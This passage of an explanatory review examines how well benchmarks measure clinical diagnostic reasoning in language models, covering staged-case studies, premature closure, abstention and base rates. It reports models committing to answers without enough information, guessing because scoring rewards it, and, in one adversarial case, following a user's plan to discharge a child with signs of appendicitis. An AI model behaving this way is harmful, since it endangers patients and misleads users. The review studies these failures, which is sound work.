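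Educators also developed exams in which actors play patients. The Canadian one had 20 cases of five or ten minutes each, and doctors ticked off what each candidate asked and examined. Tamblyn and colleagues checked which parts of the two exams predicted patients' complaints to regulators, counting only those that were upheld. In the table, a figure above 1 means doctors with lower scores drew more complaints.

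| Part of the exam | Reliability | All complaints, per 2 standard deviations lower score (95% confidence interval) | Quality-of-care complaints only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.91 | 1.25 (1.03 to 1.50) | 1.29 (0.92 to 1.80) |
| Key-feature questions | 0.64 | 1.51 (1.25 to 1.84) | 1.77 (1.25 to 2.56) |
| Actors: communication | 0.41 | 1.38 (1.18 to 1.62) | 1.38 (1.03 to 1.86) |
| Actors: history and examination | 0.66 | 0.98 (0.83 to 1.16) | 1.00 (0.74 to 1.35) |
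| Actors: problem-solving | 0.54 | 1.02 (0.88 to 1.19) | 1.01 (0.76 to 1.33) |

The key-feature questions gave the highest figures, though they made up only a quarter of the written exam's score. The history and examination checklist predicted nothing, although it came from the most realistic part of the testing. Tamblyn and colleagues suspect the choice of material explains this, and suggest that the exam with actors should also focus on critical steps that often go wrong. A checklist that gives credit for every sensible question has the same weakness as the old paper simulations.

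However, complaints are a poor measure of diagnosis. Only 32 of the 696 upheld complaints were about inadequate assessment of the patient, and patients often don't know that a doctor failed to ask something. Good history-taking may well prevent missed diagnoses without affecting the number of complaints.

### Do medical benchmarks measure what people say they measure?

In psychology, a construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or diagnostic skill. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the construct it is meant to measure. Alaa and colleagues argue that medical benchmarks need evidence of construct validity before anyone uses their scores to claim that a model can reason like a doctor.

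Evidence that a test is valid can be divided into three kinds. Criterion validity means that scores correlate with an outside result, such as correct diagnoses of real patients. Content validity means that the questions cover the relevant work. Construct validity, in the older and narrower sense, means that differences in scores come from differences in the skill itself, so that better diagnosticians rank higher.

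Alaa and colleagues matched each MedQA question to ten hospital notes in which the doctor's assessment and plan named the same drug or diagnosis. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and five medical models, all now old. GPT-4 scored 71% on MedQA and 28% on the notes, while Llama 3 scored 54% and 48%. PMY MedLlama had the best MedQA score (75%) but scored only 36% on the notes. Across the seven models, the correlation between the two scores works out at about zero.

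They also calculated how often a model was right about a real case when it had answered the matching MedQA question correctly. GPT-4 was right 29% of the time, barely above its 28% for all the notes. The other models were 3 to 14 percentage points above their overall rates, so for them a correct exam answer was some indication that they would be right about the real case.

The experiment is a proof of concept, and its numbers are not very reliable. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and its 71% on MedQA is well below the 86% others have reported. Some of the matches may also be poor, because two patients can share a diagnosis and have little else in common. Hospital notes record what a doctor has already found out, so even this test starts at a later stage of diagnosis than an undifferentiated case does.

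The real notes mentioned many more medical concepts than the vignettes did, including many details irrelevant to the decision. MedQA also had too many diagnostic questions relative to treatment questions.

Benchmarks in other fields have similar problems. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles from leading AI conferences and recommends better standards for showing that a benchmark measures what its makers claim.

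In a 2026 position paper, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues argue that benchmarks can still help developers find promising models but cannot justify using a model in a clinic. They point out that some systems with modest benchmark scores have later helped in practice, while others with strong results on past data have failed.

Others would replace question sets with simulated conversations, or with studies of whether a model improves doctors' decisions. Alaa and colleagues reply that most researchers cannot put a model into a health system, and that a simulated conversation is also a constructed test that needs validating. The Canadian results support the second point, because history-taking scores did not predict complaints even in a test with live actors and trained observers.

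## How much do models lose when a case is revealed in stages?

A staged evaluation reveals a case in steps and scores the model at each step, so it can show how much worse a model does when it has less information about the same patient. The best-known result comes from *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 language models. The models did best on the final diagnosis and often failed more than 80% of the questions about the differential diagnosis, in large part because a nearly perfect list earned no credit. With partial credit, they scored about 21 percentage points lower on the differential diagnosis than on the final one, and it is unclear how much of that gap is due to having less information.

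### Twenty-nine cases in steps

Rao and colleagues, mostly at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference published by the drug company Merck. Each case gives the history of the illness, a check for other symptoms, physical examination findings and test results, with questions along the way. The questions cover differential diagnosis, diagnostic testing, final diagnosis, management (such as treatment) and miscellaneous clinical reasoning. At each step, the models received the case so far and their own earlier answers, and they continued even after a mistake. Each model worked through every case three times, which produced 16,254 responses (21 models × 3 runs × 258 questions).

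The oldest models, such as Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are from 2024. The newest are GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all from the second half of 2025, so the results don't cover the strongest models of December 2026.

Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, but failure rates varied much more by question type. According to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), all 21 models failed more than 80% of the differential questions and less than 40% of the final diagnosis questions.

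Rao and colleagues conclude that doctors keep several possibilities open and refine them, whereas models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". If they are right, this is premature closure, and it would fit the view that wide knowledge alone does not prevent it. The researchers also warn that benchmarks which reward only the correct final answer may encourage this.

### What counted as a failure

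A differential question in the MSD Manual lists several conditions and lets the reader select more than one. For example, the question in Merck Manuals' *Left-sided Abdominal Pain in a 45-yr-old Man* asks which diagnoses "cannot be excluded based on history and physical examination". The model in effect had to decide yes or no on each option, and its answer counted as a failure if any of those decisions was wrong.

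Suppose a question about the man with the four-week cough lists eight conditions. The correct answer is the seven that the doctor cannot yet exclude: a lingering viral infection, asthma, acid reflux, a drug side effect, heart failure, tuberculosis and lung cancer. The eighth, a collapsed lung, doesn't fit the examination. One model selects all seven except acid reflux. Another selects only the viral infection, missing lung cancer, tuberculosis and heart failure. The first answer is far more useful to a doctor, but both count as failures.

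Some staged tests give partial credit. In *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, kidney specialists could give one point out of two to an answer they considered reasonable but suboptimal.

An all-or-nothing rule lowers scores most on questions with long lists of options. If a model judges each option correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* options right with probability *p*ⁿ. A model that is right about 85% of options would get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). The table shows the share of questions that such a model would fail.

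| Options in the question | 75% of options judged correctly | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68% | 48% | 19% |
| 6 | 82% | 62% | 26% |
| 10 | 94% | 80% | 40% |

*Clinical performance of AI models*, Peter Attia MD's commentary on the study, puts accuracy on the differential questions at about 75%. At that level, six options would push the failure rate above 80% if errors were independent. Lists of that length are plausible. *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (Chai and Zomorrodi, 2025), which uses cases from the same manual, illustrates its scoring with a differential of five correct diagnoses, and a question would normally add some wrong ones. But a model that misreads a case will often misjudge several options at once, so perfect answers are more common than the formula predicts, and it takes a longer list to reach the same failure rate.

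Scoring individual answers adds some noise. The models answered in free text, and a single medical student matched each response to the options. If a model called reflux "possible but unlikely", the student had to decide whether that counted as selecting reflux. Susana Manso García, a family doctor quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), praised the study's design but noted that scoring by students introduces some subjectivity.

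Some of the publicity mixed strict and lenient scores. Mass General Brigham's press release *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that all the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time and failed on the differential more than 80% of the time. But according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time*, only the best models got their failure rate on final diagnoses down to about 9% under the strict rule. The 90% figure therefore seems to include partial credit. The Becker's headline is also misleading, because a model could name the right disease and still fail for listing one extra condition.

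### The gap with partial credit

The study's regression gives a better idea of the size of the gap. It estimates that, compared with diagnostic testing questions, accuracy was 0.08 lower on differential questions (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.09) and 0.13 higher on final diagnosis questions (0.12 to 0.15), a gap of 0.21 between the two. Under the strict rule the gap would be at least 0.40, since every model failed more than 80% of differential questions and less than 40% of final diagnosis questions. The accuracy scores in the regression must therefore include partial credit.

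An earlier study by the same group, *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (Rao, Pang and colleagues, 2023), found a similar gap. The researchers gave 36 MSD cases to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and awarded a point for each correct decision. ChatGPT scored 60.3% on differential questions and 76.9% on final diagnoses, a gap of 16.6 points.

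Marc Succi, the corresponding author of both studies, said in Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) that performance on differential diagnosis had not improved much in three years. With partial credit, scores seem to have risen from about 60% to about 75%. Final diagnosis scores rose too, so the gap between the two did not close. The comparison is rough because the newer study used fewer cases and may have measured accuracy differently.

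The number of responses also makes the newer study look larger than it is. It has 29 cases, so all 21 models answered the same 29 or so differential questions. If the answer key is debatable in a few cases, all the models lose points on the same questions, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of a shared flaw in reasoning than it might seem.

### The PrIME-LLM score

The study's main measure is a new score called PrIME-LLM (Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs). Succi told Medical Economics that the score penalises uneven performance, whereas an ordinary average can hide a serious weakness in one area. In practice, the penalty for uneven performance is small.

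To calculate it, plot the model's accuracy on the five types of question along five axes that spread out from a centre at equal angles of 72°, then join the points to make a pentagon. The score is the area of this pentagon divided by the area for a perfect model. Two neighbouring accuracies, *a*₁ and *a*₂, form a triangle with the centre, and its area is ½ *a*₁*a*₂ sin 72°. For a perfect model, each triangle has an area of ½ sin 72°. That factor cancels out, which leaves the average of the products of neighbouring accuracies:

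PrIME-LLM = (*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5

A model with the same accuracy *a* on every type of question scores *a*². Squaring the overall accuracies of 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81, about the same spread as the published scores, which range from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. Squaring alone would therefore produce most of the wider spread that Rao and colleagues cite as evidence of differences that raw accuracy obscures. The scores and the overall accuracies also rank the models almost identically, with a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.98.

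The PrIME-LLM score penalizes uneven performance only slightly. A model that scores 0.95 on four types of question and 0.50 on the fifth has an average of 0.86 and a PrIME-LLM score of 0.73. A model that scores 0.86 on all five gets 0.74. A hospital that wants to know about weakness in early diagnosis would learn more from the five separate accuracies.

The accuracies behind the score must include partial credit. Grok 4 fully solved less than 20% of the differential questions but scored 0.78. Under the formula, a model with 0.20 on the differential axis would score only 0.68, even with perfect scores on the other four.

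### Do the models collapse onto one answer?

A high failure rate is weak evidence that models settle on a single diagnosis, because a model also fails if it keeps too many conditions open. The failures would support that claim only if most of them came from leaving out conditions.

The results of Chai and Zomorrodi suggest that GPT-4o, one of the 21 models in the newer study by Rao and colleagues, did not collapse onto one diagnosis. Chai and Zomorrodi scored answers by the share of the correct options that the model selected, and GPT-4o selected 71.1% of them on differential questions. A model that chose only one diagnosis would score at most 20% on a question with five correct options.

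This measure has the opposite weakness, though, since a model that selected every option would score 100%. In the Substack post *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd makes the same criticism of a different study, whose scoring did not penalize excess or wrong tests. The answer options may also have given GPT-4o hints, and it could still name too few diagnoses when a patient describes a cough and there are no options to choose from.

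The good results on final diagnoses are also some evidence against a harmful collapse. Although the models could see their own earlier answers, they usually either favoured the correct diagnosis early on or switched to it when the test results arrived. But a decisive test result could make even a model that rarely revises its answers switch, so we learn little from this about how models respond to weaker evidence.

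### Would more reasoning help?

Many recent models can work through a problem at length before they answer. Rao and colleagues left this feature off where it was optional, along with web search. Succi defended testing off-the-shelf models, saying that patients and most doctors use them. But Peter Attia MD points out that ordinary users can turn on both features, so the test may understate how well the models work for them.

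Models that always reason before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, also failed more than 80% of the differential questions. Models optimised for reasoning did better overall, with an average PrIME-LLM score of 0.76 against 0.67 for the others. In the regression, their accuracy was 0.04 higher. Even this advantage may not be due to reasoning, because most of these models were also newer.

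Chai and Zomorrodi tried to induce more careful reasoning with MedPrompt, a prompting method that shows the model worked examples, asks it to think step by step and combines its answers over several orderings of the options. This raised GPT-4o's score on choosing tests from 30.8% to 50.7%, but lowered its score on differential questions from 71.1% to 56.0%. With so few cases, only a handful of their comparisons were statistically significant. They also tested Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but switched off Gemini's built-in reasoning, so the study doesn't show how such reasoning would affect the scores.

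A script concordance test measures reasoning under uncertainty more directly. The test-taker reads a vignette, then a new fact, and judges how that fact changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the case for a treatment. PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* describes a collection of 750 such questions, published in 2025. The preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* reports that the reasoning model o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o on a test of this kind, although it usually beats GPT-4o on medical benchmarks.

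More reasoning therefore did not reliably help these models with uncertain diagnoses. But o1-preview, released in September 2024, was one of the first reasoning models, so the strongest models of December 2026 may not have the same weakness.

### Less information, or a harder question?

The differential and final diagnosis questions differ in format as well as in the amount of information they give. In the version that Chai and Zomorrodi used, a final diagnosis question has only one correct option, so a model guessing among six options would be right one time in six (17%). In a differential question, a model guessing yes or no for each of six options would get them all right one time in 64 (under 2%). Partial credit reduces this difference but does not make the two scores equivalent.

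Chai and Zomorrodi also disagree with Rao and colleagues about which stage is hardest. All three models they tested scored lowest on choosing tests, moderately well on the differential and almost perfectly on the final diagnosis. They gave the models the correct answers from earlier stages and did not penalise extra selections. The weakest stage may therefore depend on how researchers run and score the evaluation. In both studies, the final diagnosis was the easiest stage, as expected when the model has already seen the decisive test results.

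The manual asks about the differential only after giving a full history and a physical examination, although Arya Rao, the lead author, said in the Mass General Brigham press release that models struggle at "the open-ended start of a case, when there isn't much information". Succi told TechTarget in *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* that the model "has to form its own differential", but the manual's questions list the candidate diagnoses. The model therefore gets much of the help that an exam question gives, and it might do worse without it.

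It might also do well compared with doctors, whom neither study tested. Deciding which diagnoses "cannot be excluded" takes judgement, because a history and an examination rarely exclude anything completely. The questions also differ in which diagnoses they require. The answer to Merck Manuals' *Chest Pain in a 49-yr-old Woman* should include only diagnoses that are common or dangerous, while MSD Manuals' *Leg Tingling in 20-yr-old Woman* has both a preliminary and an essential differential. Good doctors could easily disagree with the answer key about one option, and they too would fail under the strict rule. Rao and colleagues say that they did not design the study to compare models with clinicians, yet they contrast the models with clinicians who preserve uncertainty. Doctors do not always preserve uncertainty. Voytovich and colleagues found premature closure at every level of training,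 and in a study of emergency patients described by Peter Attia MD, o1-preview had its clearest advantage over physicians at triage, when the least information was available.

The gap with partial credit is still worth taking seriously. It appeared in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and again in 2025 with much stronger models, and at 75% accuracy, about one in four decisions on whether to keep considering a condition was wrong. The cause would be easier to identify if researchers asked the same question at every step, such as which five diagnoses are most likely and which others are too dangerous to ignore. If the models' answers still got much worse with fewer facts, and doctors given the same facts did better, the problem would be how models handle uncertainty. If doctors' answers got worse by the same amount, the early facts may not have been enough to tell the diseases apart.

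## Do models commit to an answer too soon?

Rao and colleagues could not show that models settle on one diagnosis too early, because a model also failed their test if it kept too many conditions open. A more direct test is to ask questions that nobody should answer yet and see whether the model answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models this way, and they often answered. But some of those answers seem to result more from following the question's format than from premature closure.

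Their definition is broader than the one usually used for doctors. They count any "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty", which includes giving advice or following an unsafe instruction when it would be safer to ask a question, refuse, send the patient for urgent care or abstain (decline to answer). Between November 2025 and April 2026, they tested DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These models and those in the related studies are older than the strongest models of December 2026.

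### Exam questions with the right answer removed

Handler and colleagues took 500 MedQA questions and deleted the correct option from half of them. They shuffled the two halves together and told the models to choose the best answer, or to abstain if no option was appropriate. When the correct option was missing, Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose an answer 55% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 81%. The average across models was about 70% on both MedQA and AfriMed-QA, a set of questions from medical schools across Africa.

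An earlier study, *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), made nearly the same change and found lower error rates. It replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether that was now the right answer, which left 68 questions for the test. All six models did worse on the altered questions than on the originals. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell the least, from 93% to 84%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell the most, from 81% to 43%. Bedi and colleagues suspect that models rely on familiar patterns when they should reason.

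Both studies tested DeepSeek R1, which got 16% of the altered questions wrong in the first and 78% in the second. One likely reason is that Bedi and colleagues listed "none" among the options, so a model could reject the others and still pick an option. In the newer study, it had to leave the choice blank. Handler and colleagues also don't mention having a clinician check their questions, so some may still have had a defensible answer.

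A model that can identify the right diagnosis might still pick a wrong one from a list that omits it. Suppose we delete "lung cancer" from the answer choices in the exam version of the cough case. The task is still to choose the most likely diagnosis, and one of the four remaining diseases must be likelier than the others. A model that picks viral bronchitis may have identified the man's cancer and then followed the literal wording of the question by choosing the likeliest disease listed.

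In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) showed that models follow instructions to choose an answer even when none is correct. They gave models simple addition problems, each with two wrong answers, and told them to reply only with A or B. GPT-4o never objected, although it solved every problem when one of the answers was correct. Models objected about as rarely to medical questions with no correct option.

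People also commit to answers too soon. Of 50 volunteers who took a similar test with three trick questions, 14 noticed none of them. The paper reports that over 80% struggled, but given those 14, its average of 2.02 trick questions noticed per person means that at most 21 of the 50 missed any.

The wording of the option to abstain also matters. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct option in 500 questions from Indian entrance exams with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose it only 19% of the time, and GPT-4o 38%. But the questions still contained all their facts, so a model could reasonably reject that statement as false. GPT-5 may also have detected a problem, since its average stated confidence was 81% on the original questions and 69% on the altered ones. GPT-4o's fell only from 91% to 86%.

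In 2025, Griot and colleagues argued that language models lack the metacognition (knowledge of what they know) that reliable medical reasoning requires. Newer results are better but still far from perfect on MetaMedQA, a benchmark that includes questions with missing answers and questions that nobody can answer. In *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), GPT-5.5 recognised 68% of the questions with missing answers and 56% of the unanswerable ones, while the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano recognised 19% and 26%. GPT-5.5 still reported high confidence when it was wrong.

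### Exam questions with facts removed

Most of these altered questions are missing only an answer option, but in an early case the facts themselves are incomplete. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) came closer to an early case in *Knowing When to Abstain*. They had GPT-4.1 mini find and delete key details from exam questions, then added an option to abstain. Human annotators judged that abstaining was right for 78% of a sample of these questions, but the model abstained on only 13% of those.

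These figures are imprecise because the percentages fit a sample of only 49 questions, with the model abstaining on seven. In another of their results, which covers far more data, adding an option to abstain generally increased the tested models' uncertainty much more than deleting key facts did. The models apparently responded more to the list of options than to the missing evidence.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from many fields and found that the leading ones almost never abstained when they should have on the medical set MediQ. The models in that comparison included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024.

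### Vague questions from patients

HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, is closer to how patients use a chatbot. A model writes the next reply in each of 5,000 conversations about health. For each conversation, physicians wrote a list of criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria the reply meets, divided by the total of the positive points.

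A list for the man with the four-week cough might give 6 points for asking about weight loss and blood, give 4 for saying when to see a doctor, and take off 5 for calling it bronchitis outright. A reply that calls it bronchitis and says when to see a doctor, but asks nothing, would score (4 − 5) / 10, or −10%. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the best average scores doubled within a year, but models remained unreliable in emergencies and at seeking missing context.

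Handler and colleagues picked 861 of these conversations. Besides the normal score, each reply got a yes-or-no label for premature closure. The overall closure rate ranged from 21% for GPT-5.4 to 45% for DeepSeek R1, but it varied greatly with the type of question:

- For 181 vague questions with no sign of danger, the rate was 73% to 96%.
- For 180 vague questions that might be urgent, it was 5% to 36%.
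- Another 250 questions called for a reply that expressed uncertainty or asked for more information.
- The last 250 gave enough context for a direct answer, so answering them directly did not count as closure.

The overall rates depend heavily on this mix. Leaving out the last group, where closure was hardly possible, raises them from 21–45% to roughly 29–63%. The vague, seemingly harmless questions made up about a fifth of the set but produced more than half of the closures.

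Handler and colleagues conclude that models detect explicit danger but not missing context. That may be right, but different scoring criteria may also explain part of the gap between the two groups of vague questions. A model failed a seemingly harmless question if it answered without asking for clarification, and a possibly urgent one if it gave advice without directing the patient to urgent care. It could therefore pass a possibly urgent question by saying "go to hospital now" without asking anything.

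### A list of causes that counted as closure

One of the seemingly harmless questions came from a patient whose hands kept trembling for no clear reason. Grok 3 replied with a detailed differential diagnosis, advice for the meantime and a recommendation for follow-up care. This reply counted as premature closure. A doctor would hardly call it that, since Grok named many possible causes and sent the patient to someone who could do an examination. The reply might even have counted as abstaining under Kirichenko and colleagues' definition, which includes expressing uncertainty and giving partial answers.

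Still, the reply was probably not a good one, as it scored only 8% on the physicians' criteria. A tremor can come from a new medicine, too much coffee or Parkinson's disease, and one question about medicines might have shortened the list considerably. Grok gave general information when it should have asked a question, and it might have passed if it had ended the same list with one. The rate of 73–96% therefore mostly measures how often models fail to ask, rather than how often they fix on one disease.

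GPT-5.4 assigned the labels behind the main results, and Claude Opus 4.7 served as a second judge. Both were also among the five models tested. By its own labels, GPT-5.4 had the lowest closure rate on HealthBench. The two judges agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.685 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Handler and colleagues say the results held with either judge. But both judges could still differ from doctors, especially since it is debatable whether a list of causes is a premature answer.

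The study also used 191 adversarial queries, which physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers. Closure rates were also high on these, at 59% to 91%. In one query, a five-year-old has fever, sharp pain in the lower right of the abdomen and several classic signs of appendicitis. The user tells the model to write discharge notes with antibiotic tablets and a check-up in the morning. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 followed this plan, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. This is dangerous, but the query contained enough information to identify the problem, so the fault was following the user's instructions rather than deciding on too few facts.

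### What a safety prompt gained and cost

Handler and colleagues also tried a safety prompt, an extra instruction given to the model before the question. For exam questions, they told the model to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct. For conversations, they told it to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and to express uncertainty when it lacked the information to give safe advice. Each cell of the table shows the closure rate with the ordinary prompt, followed by the rate with the safety prompt.

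| Model | MedQA, correct option removed | HealthBench conversations | Adversarial queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

The prompt helped every model on every test. Grok 3 improved most on the exam questions, but it also became less accurate on those that still had a correct option. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on those questions, on average. In the conversations, scores on the physicians' criteria rose by roughly one to three points.

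A better prompt might help more. The ordinary prompt for conversations called for a "clear, direct" response, which may have encouraged the models to answer without asking anything. The safety prompt included an instruction to express uncertainty but none to ask questions, even though failing to ask was the most common type of failure.

The models also rank differently from test to test. Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the removed-answer exam questions and best on the adversarial queries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the exam questions and second worst in the conversations. If all three tests measured a single tendency to commit too soon, we would expect the same models to do badly on each. Five models are too few to settle this, but the differences in ranking are a reason not to treat a removed-answer score as a measure of how a model handles a vague complaint.

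### How far should a new fact move a diagnosis?

Script concordance tests come closer to measuring the premature closure that people worry about in doctors, because the test-taker must judge how a new fact should change an existing hypothesis. Suppose a doctor suspects lung cancer in the man with the cough, then learns that he has never smoked. The test-taker says whether this makes cancer much less likely, slightly less likely or no less likely. The score depends on how well the answers match those of a panel of experts.

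McCoy and colleagues (2025) built the collection of such questions on which GPT-4o beat o1-preview, drawing on ten sets from several countries. Nine of the sets had not been released before, so the models are unlikely to have memorised most of the answers. The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 fully trained physicians. The models matched or beat the students on several of the sets but did not reach the level of senior residents or physicians.

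The published version covers ten models. According to PC Med Project, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. Models too often answered that a new fact made a drastic difference, and they often answered that a fact mattered when it should have changed nothing. Models trained for reasoning gave the extreme answers especially often.

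This is evidence of overconfidence, but it does not quite fit the usual description of premature closure, in which a doctor clings to the first diagnosis and discounts contradictory evidence. A model that overreacts to each new fact might decide on cancer too early, then drop the idea just as quickly when the next fact suggests another diagnosis. Some of the extreme answers may also reflect how models use a rating scale. The newest of the named models date from the first half of 2025, so repeating the test with current ones would be useful.

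### Why models might answer too readily

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes models' guessing to the way developers score them. Most tests, including MedQA, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining, so it should always guess. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests teach them to answer every question. This argument about incentives does not show how much of models' behaviour in medical conversations comes from scoring.

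Some experiments suggest that models do commit too soon. Kirichenko and colleagues compared models before and after training for step-by-step reasoning, which typically rewards correct final answers. After the training, the models abstained 24% less on average and often invented the missing facts. Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training, also abstained less after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal states reflect when a problem has no solution, but their answers don't mention it.

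However, of the models that Bedi and colleagues tested, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, coped best when "none of the other answers" was correct. The results may be compatible, because noticing that a question leaves out a crucial fact may be a separate skill from seeing that no option fits. Reasoning helps with the latter because the model has to work out the answer.

Training models to follow instructions may also make them commit too soon. Góral and colleagues found that Qwen2-Math-7B rejected 99% of the impossible sums before its developers trained it to be a helpful assistant, and 16% afterwards. DeepSeekMath-7B fell from 92% to 12% after training on instructions, but rose to 100% after further training on human preferences, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the details of the training. ICT Health's *AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*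 also reports that some methods for making models more helpful increased the overconfidence that McCoy and colleagues saw, though it gives no figures.

These causes could work through two faults. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets of Miscalibration* (2026) points out that a model may have too much confidence in a diagnosis, or may have low confidence in it and give it anyway because its training favours a response. GPT-5 showed signs of the second fault when its confidence dropped on the altered entrance exam questions but it still answered most of them. An instruction to abstain when unsure should help with that fault. It can do little for a model that is confident in a wrong diagnosis, which needs better calibration, meaning closer agreement between its stated probabilities and how often it is right.

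### Deferring too often

A model that never answered would avoid premature closure but would be useless to patients. Someone with an ordinary cold would get a string of questions or a needless trip to the doctor. Any test that rewards holding back therefore also needs questions that the model should answer directly.

Handler and colleagues checked for over-deferral using the 250 conversations that had enough context. The models asked for clarification or recommended urgent care in only 3.5% of these on average, and the safety prompt did not change that. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that when models abstained, they were usually right to. Over-deferral therefore seems to have been a much smaller problem in these models than answering too soon, at least when the question clearly contained enough information.

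Borderline questions are harder to judge, and there is little evidence on them. Machcha and colleagues say that their model rarely abstained without need, because 71% of its abstentions were appropriate. If their sample did have 49 questions, that would be five of seven abstentions. The other two would be among only 11 questions that the annotators thought a model should answer, so the model would have abstained needlessly on 18% of those.

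## Do models use the right base rates for first visits?

The likelihood of each disease partly determines whether a model should answer, ask a question or send the patient to hospital. A good estimate starts from the base rate, which is usually much lower at a first visit than exam questions suggest. On most questions about the likelihood of a disease, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and o1-preview (2024) came closer to the evidence than a large group of US clinicians. But both models greatly overestimated the chance of pneumonia in a patient with a cough and fever.

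### Bayes' rule and the man with the cough

Bayes' rule tells us how much a new finding should change the probability of a disease. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

A finding's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. Suppose 0.4% of patients like the 60-year-old with a four-week cough have lung cancer. He then mentions that he has lost his appetite, which has a likelihood ratio of about 5. Multiplying his initial odds of cancer, 0.004 / 0.996 or about 0.004, by 5 gives odds of about 0.02, which is a probability of about 2%.

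Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 10,000 such patients, 40 have lung cancer and 9,960 do not. If 20% of those with cancer and 4% of the others have lost their appetite, that makes 8 patients with cancer and 398 without. So 8 of the 406 patients who have lost their appetite, or about 2%, have lung cancer.

Suppose a model has learned from a question bank in which a quarter of the men with a long-lasting cough have lung cancer. It starts from odds of 0.25 / 0.75, or one to three. The same loss of appetite raises the odds to five to three, a probability of about 63%. The model has interpreted the finding correctly, but its estimate is about thirty times too high because it started from the wrong base rate.

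### Is 0.4% the right starting point?

*The CAPER studies* (Hamilton, 2009) reviews research that measured these numbers in family practice. The lung cancer study, first published in 2005, covered patients aged 40 and over at all 19 practices in Exeter, England. It compared 247 people with lung cancer to others of the same age and sex at the same practices. The researchers used records from the two years before diagnosis, so patients' later memories could not distort the results.

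Cough was the most common symptom, recorded for 65% of the patients with cancer. But it was also common in people without cancer, so its likelihood ratio was only about 2. The background risk of lung cancer was 0.18%, and doubling it gives 0.36%, close to the assumed 0.4%. *Is symptom-based diagnosis of lung cancer possible?* (Okoli, Kostopoulou and Delaney, 2018) cites a larger British study that found a likelihood ratio of 2.5 for cough, which would give 0.45%.

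The man is also tired, and fatigue has a likelihood ratio of about 2 as well. Multiplying again gives about 0.7%, and including his loss of appetite gives about 3.5%. These last figures may be too high, because multiplying likelihood ratios assumes that the findings are independent among people with the disease and among people without it. Someone who feels ill for any reason is likely to be tired and to have little appetite.

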